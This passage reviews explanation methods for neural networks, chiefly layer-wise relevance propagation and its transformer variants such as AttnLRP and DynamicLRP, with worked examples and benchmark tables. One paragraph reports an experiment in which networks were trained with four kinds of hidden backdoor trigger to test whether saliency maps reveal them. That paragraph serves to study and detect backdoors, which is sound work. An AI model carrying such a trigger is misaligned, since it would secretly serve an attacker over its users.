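The second theorem concerns deeper networks and assumes that the weight vectors of a hidden layer have equal length and are at right angles to each other. If the signal arriving at this layer is proportional to the layer's activations, the map below aligns with the input at least as well as it would with a random signal. Suppose the input is (2, 1) and the two units have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their activations are 2 and 1. A signal of (2, 1) returns the input exactly, while a signal of (1, 1) returns (1, 1), whose cosine similarity with the input is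 0.95. Alignment in one layer therefore helps alignment in the next, which Zheng and colleagues call cascade alignment. On this account, random weights in the top layers do not matter much, because filtering also aligns the signal from those layers with the activations.

### Experiments on alignment

Zheng and colleagues tested this on ImageNet images with a trained and a random VGG-16. They replaced the ordinary gradient with a filtering rule in more and more layers, from the top down. Alignment generally rose with each replacement. It was much higher in the random network, whose weight vectors were nearly at right angles to each other and similar in length. The trained network met these conditions less closely, so the second theorem describes it only roughly.

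They then tried three kinds of random weights. Weights that pointed equally in all directions worked about as well as normally distributed ones, and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 worked noticeably worse. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence against the earlier theory, which they say predicts that normally distributed weights do best. However, the theory's proof assumes normally distributed weights, so it doesn't predict how well other kinds would work.

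Another experiment set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomizing them, leaving only 0.25% of the inputs in the fully connected layers. The maps lost much of their content. Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence against the rank-1 account, under which the top layers should not matter. But the rank-1 theorem excludes matrices with columns of zeros or columns at right angles, and removing nearly all the connections tends to produce such matrices. The experiment does show that maps can be insensitive to random weights and still be sensitive to other changes.

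A test of Binder and colleagues' argument about large activations compared maps computed from only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations with maps computed from only the weakest 10% of those above zero. The maps differed when the layer was near the input but not when it was near the output. Large activations are therefore not necessary for a stable map. This does not refute their objection that some stability is legitimate.

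### Information or score

Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show the input information a network uses in its decision and should not be read as scores for individual pixels. This would explain why the methods do well in deletion tests despite ignoring later layers. The brightest pixels are those that activate many units, so removing them disrupts the network whichever class it would have predicted.

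If a map contains the information itself, one can feed it back into the network as an image. Zheng and colleagues rescale the map to the range of the original pixels and measure how much the decision changes. If $c$ lists the contributions of the last layer's features to the chosen class for the original image, and $c^*$ lists them for the map, their measure is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\lVert c^* - c\rVert_1}{\lVert c\rVert_1},$$

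where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. If the original contributions are (4, 2) and the map produces (3, 1), $S$ is about 0.67. If the map produces (0, 7), $S$ is −0.5.

They applied this to a network with 92.47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using guided backpropagation. The values formed two clusters, one above zero and one below. The network made more errors on images in the lower cluster, where the map alone was not enough to support the decision. A conventional test that inserts only the highest-scoring pixels separated correct from incorrect decisions less well. That test deletes pixels with negative scores, which on this account also carry information.

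Zheng and colleagues also trained networks with four kinds of backdoor, in which a hidden trigger makes the network choose the attacker's class. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted the trigger in all four. The map alone was enough to preserve the decision for BadNet and Dynamic, but the decision changed for InputAware, whose triggers work only on the image they were made for, and for WaNet, which distorts the whole image. A benchmark that uses only triggers like BadNet's therefore does not test features that depend on their context.

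These results support the claim that the maps contain information that matters to the network, but they give less support to the claim that each map shows the information behind a particular decision. A guided backpropagation map hardly changes with the class being explained, so it can show the features of both a cat and a dog without showing which features counted in favour of "cat".

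## Propagation rules for transformers and language models, 2022 to 2026

Researchers designed the earlier propagation rules for units that add up weighted inputs and then apply a nonlinearity. Transformers also multiply activations by one another and rescale whole groups of them. Gradient × input no longer conserves relevance at either step, and the rules for weighted sums do not cover them.

### What a transformer adds

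A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. Attention layers pass information between tokens. Each token produces a query, a key and a value by multiplying its embedding by learned matrices. To update one token, the layer compares that token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token, turns the resulting scores $z_i$ into weights $p_i$ with the softmax function, and averages the values $v_i$ with those weights:

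$$z_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{i'} e^{z_{i'}}}, \qquad o = \sum_i p_i v_i .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. Each attention layer runs several such mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. MLP blocks, small feed-forward networks applied to each token separately, sit between the attention layers. Normalization layers keep the activations at a steady scale. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, while RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square.

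*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used an early adaptation of LRP to score attention heads. Its backward pass therefore stopped at the layer containing the heads instead of continuing to the input, which avoided part of the difficulty.

### Where the total goes wrong

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) treated gradient × input as a propagation rule, checked whether each part of a transformer conserved relevance, and found that attention heads and LayerNorm did not.

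An attention head that reads two tokens shows the first problem. Suppose the tokens have values of 8 and 4 and scores of about 1.1 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output, which we also take as the logit, is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. Gradient × input assigns 6 and 1 to the two values, which already add up to 7. But the scores also affect the output. The derivative with respect to the first score is 0.75 × (8 − 7) = 0.75, and multiplying it by the score gives about 0.824. Because the score is the product of a query and a key, each of them receives the full 0.824, which brings the total to about 8.65 instead of 7.

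Ali and colleagues derived a general formula for this excess. In the example, it equals twice the covariance between scores and values under the attention weights. Heads whose scores and values vary together therefore get too much or too little weight in the explanation.

The second problem is more drastic. Doubling every input of a normalization layer leaves its output practically unchanged, so the gradient is almost zero in the direction of the input, and gradient × input sums to almost nothing. For example, RMSNorm divides the inputs 1 and 7 by 5 and outputs 0.2 and 1.4. If the logit is their sum, 1.6, gradient × input returns 0.168 and −0.168. For LayerNorm, Ali and colleagues proved that

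$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the relevance survives.

### Attention weights and normalization factors as constants

Ali and colleagues solved both problems by treating part of the calculation as fixed. With the attention weights held constant, a head is a linear layer that averages the values, and the LRP-0 formula applies:

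$$R_{v_i} = \frac{p_i v_i}{\sum_{i'} p_{i'} v_{i'}}\, R_o .$$

The two values in the example receive 6 and 1, and the queries and keys receive nothing. LayerNorm also becomes linear when its divisor is held constant, because subtracting a mean is linear. In the RMSNorm example, the inputs receive 0.2 and 1.4 when the divisor is held constant.

Implementing these rules takes little code in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Its `detach()` function stops the gradient from passing through a quantity. The user applies it to the attention weights and the divisors, then computes gradient × input as usual.

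Ali and colleagues left the gradient unchanged elsewhere. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations therefore lacked a rule for the activation functions inside MLP blocks. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. At an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.84 but has a slope of 1.08, so gradient × input turns a relevance of 0.84 into 1.08. Later methods pass the relevance through unchanged, as LRP does for ReLU.

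To test the rules, Ali and colleagues started with a text made of placeholder tokens and restored the original tokens, most relevant first. They recorded the probability of the correct class and computed the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area is better. They used the same procedure on graph transformers, restoring parts of a molecule or regions of a digit image.

| Method | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | BACE molecules | MNIST digits |
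|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.624 | 0.324 |
| GAE (attention weights combined with gradients) | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.426 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Attention rule only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| LayerNorm rule only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both rules | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

Using both rules gave the highest score on all nine datasets tested, four of which are in the table. Nearly all of the improvement on these four came from the LayerNorm rule. The attention rule helped more when the researchers removed the least relevant tokens from SST-2 reviews and measured how far the output moved. The error was 2.10 for gradient × input, 1.78 with the LayerNorm rule and 1.56 with both.

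The MNIST result also shows that conservation indicates little about how well a method ranks image regions. Ali and colleagues found that the sums of the gradient × input scores for this network were almost anticorrelated with its outputs, yet the scores ranked the regions nearly as well as the new rules did.

They applied the method to DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews, to explain the difference between its positive and negative outputs. Male and female names had similar distributions of relevance. The names that contributed most to a positive output included "lee", "barry" and "coen", while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" contributed most to a negative one. Names therefore affected the model's output, but some of this effect may come from the films under review. "Coen", for instance, is the name of two well-known directors.

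### AttnLRP: sharing relevance with the attention weights

Holding the attention weights constant hides why a head attended to one token rather than another. If a word in a question determines, through the query, which sentence a head attends to, the word receives no relevance for that effect. *AttnLRP* therefore assigns part of the relevance to the attention weights and propagates it through the softmax to the queries and keys.

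The first step is a rule for products. With a reference of zero, neither factor of a product contributes anything alone, and whichever factor joins second contributes the whole product. The Shapley value of each factor is therefore half. AttnLRP combines this equal split with LRP-ε for the sum over tokens:

$$R_{p_i} = R_{v_i} = \frac{p_i v_i}{2o + \varepsilon}\, R_o .$$

This formula is for one output entry. An attention weight contributes to many entries, so its total relevance is the sum of its shares from all of them.

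For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a Taylor expansion at the actual scores:

$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Big(R_{p_i} - p_i \sum_{i'} R_{p_{i'}}\Big).$$

With $N$ tokens and all scores at zero, the softmax still outputs $1/N$ for each token. *AttnLRP* argues that this part of the output does not come from the scores and that a hidden bias should absorb its relevance.

In the two-token example, the two weights receive relevances of 3 and 0.5, and so do the two values. The relevance of the first score is 1.1 × (3 − 0.75 × 3.5) ≈ 0.41, half of which goes to its query and half to its key. The second score is zero, so it receives no relevance.

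| Method | Values | Queries and keys, in total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6, 1 | 1.65 | 8.65 |
| Constant attention weights | 6, 1 | 0 | 7 |
| AttnLRP | 3, 0.5 | 0.41 | 3.91 |

The hidden bias absorbs 3.09 of the 7, so AttnLRP conserves relevance only if the bias is counted. The split of relevance between the scores also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to both scores leaves every attention weight the same but changes their relevance from (0.41, 0) to about (0.79, −0.38).

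For normalization layers, AttnLRP assigns each input the relevance of the corresponding output. *AttnLRP* derives this rule from a Taylor expansion at zero, which gives a theoretical reason for treating the divisor as constant. But it expands the softmax at the actual input, and uses zero for normalization because expanding at the actual input would lose nearly all the relevance in those layers. Sixt and Landgraf had criticised the same freedom to choose expansion points in Deep Taylor decomposition.

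### How AttnLRP performed

The AttnLRP paper compares its method with several others, including that of Ali and colleagues, which it calls CP-LRP (conservative propagation). The comparison also includes AtMan, which weakens the attention to each token in turn and measures the effect, and gradient-weighted rollout, which combines the attention maps of all layers with their gradients.

The first three result columns below give the area between two deletion curves, one for removing the least relevant parts first and one for removing the most relevant parts first. A larger area is better. For SQuAD v2, a collection of questions about short texts, the table shows how often the most relevant token was inside the correct answer. The number in parentheses is the overlap between the answer and all tokens with positive relevance.

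| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
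| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

On the image transformer ViT-B-16, AttnLRP outscored CP-LRP almost entirely because it used the LRP-γ rule in the linear layers to reduce noise. Using the same rule in CP-LRP raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06. Kernel SHAP scored 4.71.

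The new rules mattered more for the language models. The difference was largest on Mixtral, where AttnLRP found the answer in 96% of cases and CP-LRP in 50%. Mixtral sends each token through a few of its several expert networks, which adds softmax functions and products. But AtMan had better overlap than AttnLRP on Mixtral, and gradient-weighted rollout found the answer as often as AttnLRP on Flan-T5-XL. The question-answering test also assumes that a model uses only the marked answer, which *AttnLRP* acknowledges is not entirely accurate.

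AttnLRP takes much less compute than methods that alter the input. Those methods need a forward pass for every token, while AttnLRP needs one backward pass and at most two forward passes, however long the text.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies similar rules to transformers that forecast time series. It computes gradient × input with the modified backward pass and averages the absolute relevance of each input over many examples. This average stands in for the squared gradient, which measures how strongly the forecast depends on that input. However, multiplying by the input can change the ranking, since an input with a gradient of 1 and a typical size of 10 scores higher than one with a gradient of 2 and a size of 1. The proxy is more reliable when all inputs have a similar scale.

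### An independent comparison with leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares CP-LRP and AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the logit falls when one token is hidden from the model. The paper is by You, Zeng and colleagues, who had developed neither method.

AttnLRP's product rule splits relevance equally between factors, so its result depends on the order of multiplication. Suppose $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with factors of 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 6 each to $x_1$ and $x_2$. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the rule gives 12 to $x_1$ and 6 each to $x_2$ and $x_3$. For a single product of three factors, the rule would give each factor 8. Leave-one-out gives 24 to every factor in either order, because setting any factor to zero makes the output zero.

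You et al. tested how implementation affects attribution scores on MNIST digits, using attention without a softmax. Two networks had the same weights and computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79 with each other and close to zero with leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing pixels. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. Implementation invariance therefore did not ensure that scores matched the effect of removing pixels. In a standard transformer, the softmax prevents this particular reordering.

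The researchers then tested BERT, an older 12-layer language model, on two collections of film reviews. The table shows the correlation with leave-one-out and the area between the two deletion curves, and higher values are better for both.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: deletion | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
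| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on SST, but the two were practically equal on IMDB. In the deletion test, AttnLRP was slightly better on SST and CP-LRP was slightly better on IMDB. *AttnLRP* had reported a clear lead over CP-LRP on IMDB, but with LLaMa 2 instead of BERT, so that lead may not carry over to other models.

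You et al. blamed the softmax rule for much of the disagreement between AttnLRP and leave-one-out. When several scores are large but similar, the attention weights are nearly uniform and the local slope is a poor guide to the effect of removing a token. To find where this mattered, they skipped the softmax in some layers and kept AttnLRP's rule in the others. Agreement with leave-one-out improved most when they skipped it in the middle and later layers.

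Treating the attention weights as constants does not reproduce leave-one-out either. In the two-token head, masking the first token moves all the attention to the second, so the output falls from 7 to 4. Masking the second token raises the output to 8. The leave-one-out scores are 3 and −1, but CP-LRP gives the tokens 6 and 1 because it does not account for the second token drawing attention away from the first token's larger value.

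The table also casts doubt on leave-one-out as a standard. Both LRP variants beat it in the deletion test, by a wide margin on IMDB. A long review often expresses the same opinion several times, so removing one word may change the output little even if the model relies on all the words that express that opinion. A method then correlates better with leave-one-out if it assigns such a word little relevance.

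### Relevance for token positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Some models add a position vector to each embedding. Others, including the LLaMA models, use rotary encoding, which rotates every query and key by an angle that depends on the position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignored this information and so lost part of the relevance.

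For added position vectors, they divide the relevance $R(z_i)$ of the combined embedding between the position vector $P_i$ and the token embedding $E_i$, one entry at a time:

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R(z_i).$$

If one entry is 3 in the token embedding and 1 in the position vector, and their sum has a relevance of 8, the token receives 6 and the position 2. An explanation that reports only the token's 6 loses a quarter of the relevance. Stopping the propagation at the combined embedding avoids this loss without a new rule, and Ali and colleagues did this in their check of conservation.

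Rotary encoding acts inside every attention layer, so no single combined embedding contains all the position information. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as one factor of a product and use AttnLRP's rule to give it half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. They keep a separate position score for each layer, set negative values to zero, and add up the rest.

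The propagation rules conserve relevance, but the last step does not, because it drops negative values. If two layers give a position values of 5 and −4, the method uses 5 instead of their sum, 1. The final map therefore cannot show that a position counted against the output.

Bakish and colleagues compared their method with AttnLRP by restoring tokens and by removing them (pruning). Better results have a larger area under the activation curve and a smaller squared error, which measures the distance from the original output.

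| Model and test | AttnLRP | Positions only | Tokens and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7B, IMDB, restoring: area | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| LLaMa 2-7B, IMDB, restoring: error | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| Tiny-LLaMa, IMDB, restoring: error | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| Tiny-LLaMa, IMDB, pruning: error | 4.030 | 3.947 | 4.082 |
| LLaMa 3-8B, multiple choice, restoring: area | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
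| LLaMa 3-8B, next word, restoring: area | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

The combined method did better than AttnLRP in most comparisons, usually by a small margin. Bakish and colleagues claim a 51.41% improvement on Tiny-LLaMa, but that figure matches the result for the positions-only version, while the combined method reduced the error by about 39%.

Surprisingly, position scores alone did about as well as AttnLRP. However, these scores come from the relevance of queries and keys, which also depend on the word at that position, so a high score can reflect the word as well as its place in the sentence.

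A further experiment suggests that how the scores were added up mattered as much as the new rules. Without the separate sum of positive scores for each layer, the area for LLaMa 2-7B fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. This version also did worse than AttnLRP on both pruning measures and better only on the restoring error.

On photographs, the combined method's maps overlapped better with the marked objects for all three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer. For the smallest, the overlap rose from 52.9% to 55.9%. In tests that removed the most relevant patches first, AttnLRP did better in half of the comparisons.

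### Rules for single operations

Every new architecture has so far needed its own LRP code. The software for AttnLRP, for example, replaces parts of each supported model with modified versions. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) proposed DynamicLRP to avoid this by assigning a propagation rule to each basic operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, instead of to whole layers.

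Machine-learning libraries already record these operations in a computation graph, which they use to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP follows the same graph backward, but the graph lacks some of the values that LRP needs. For $c = a + b$, LRP needs the values of $a$ and $b$ to divide the relevance of $c$ between them. PyTorch does not store these values because both derivatives are 1 whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

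DynamicLRP handles this with a placeholder that Lee and Millan Arias call a Promise. The placeholder holds the relevance of $c$ while the program continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recalculate $a$ and $b$. The program then divides the relevance and updates the intermediate operations.

Residual connections can cause a deadlock, in which an addition needs a number from an operation further down the graph, but that operation first needs relevance from the addition. The program then searches ahead for the missing number without waiting for the relevance. The running time still grows with the size of the graph at the same rate as an ordinary backward pass.

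Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance at additions in proportion to the inputs' absolute values. If $c = a + b$, with $a = 3$, $b = -1$ and a relevance of 2 for $c$, then $a$ receives 1.5 and $b$ receives 0.5. LRP-0 would give them 3 and −1. Bach and colleagues had given this kind of division as an example of a misleading rule. Since transformers contain an addition at every residual connection, the choice of rule could affect the whole relevance map.

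DynamicLRP has rules for 47 kinds of operation. These covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations (99.92%) in 15 models, including Llama 3.2, the speech recogniser Whisper, and Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. An operation counts as covered if a rule exists for it, whether or not the resulting attribution is accurate. Lee and Millan Arias tested accuracy on only four of the models.

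Two of these were image networks. On VGG16, the area between the deletion curves was 1.77 for DynamicLRP, 1.69 for Zennit, an existing LRP program, and 1.50 for SmoothGrad. DynamicLRP led because it was better at identifying unimportant pixels, but it was worse than both at finding the pixels whose removal damaged the prediction most. On the image transformer ViT-b-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP tied at 1.46, compared with 0.10 for Integrated Gradients. The tie is unsurprising because the researchers had configured DynamicLRP to imitate AttnLRP. They also skipped the softmax, as Ali and colleagues had done. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second, compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP, but needed 1.6 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 0.96.

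The other two models answered SQuAD v2 questions. The most relevant token was inside the correct answer for 93.7% of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.1% with Flan-T5-large. Lee and Millan Arias compared these figures with AttnLRP's published 94%, which came from a larger version of Flan-T5, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

### From inputs to internal components

LRP computes a relevance score for every internal unit as it works backwards from the output to the input. *AttnLRP* uses these intermediate scores to find units that influence what a language model writes. Given the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the small language model Phi-1.5 predicts "Arctic". A unit in the MLP block of layer 17 was among the most relevant for this prediction. The texts that activated it most strongly were about cold temperatures, and its outgoing weights favoured words such as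 "freezing".

The researchers then switched this unit off and strongly amplified another, found with a prompt about children and sugar. The model now placed ice bears in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a third unit, associated with dryness, changed the answer to "desert". These examples show that the units affect the output in the expected direction. They are weaker evidence for the relevance scores, because strongly amplifying a unit for sweets would probably produce text about sweets whatever its score for the original prompt.

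Activation patching is a more direct test. It replaces an activation in the model's run on one prompt with its value from a run on another, and measures how the output changes. This takes one forward pass for each component tested. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

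Relevance patching (RelP, 2025) replaces the gradient in this estimate with a coefficient from LRP. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which also attributes outputs to components, cites RelP as a method for discovering circuits, the groups of components that perform a particular task.

Suppose an RMSNorm layer receives the inputs 1 and 7 and divides them by their root mean square, 5. The gradient of the second output, 1.4, with respect to the second input is only 0.004, because the divisor grows with the input. The replacement holds the divisor constant, which raises the coefficient to 1/5 = 0.2.

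| New value of the second input | Actual change in output | Gradient estimate | LRP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −2.8 | −0.056 | −2.8 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.024 | −1.2 |

Replacing 7 with −7 leaves the divisor at 5, so the LRP estimate is exact, while the gradient estimate includes almost none of the effect. Replacing 7 with 1 reduces the divisor from 5 to 1. The gradient estimate is far too small in this case, and the LRP estimate is three times too large. The LRP coefficient therefore works best for swaps that change what an activation represents without changing the scale of the layer.
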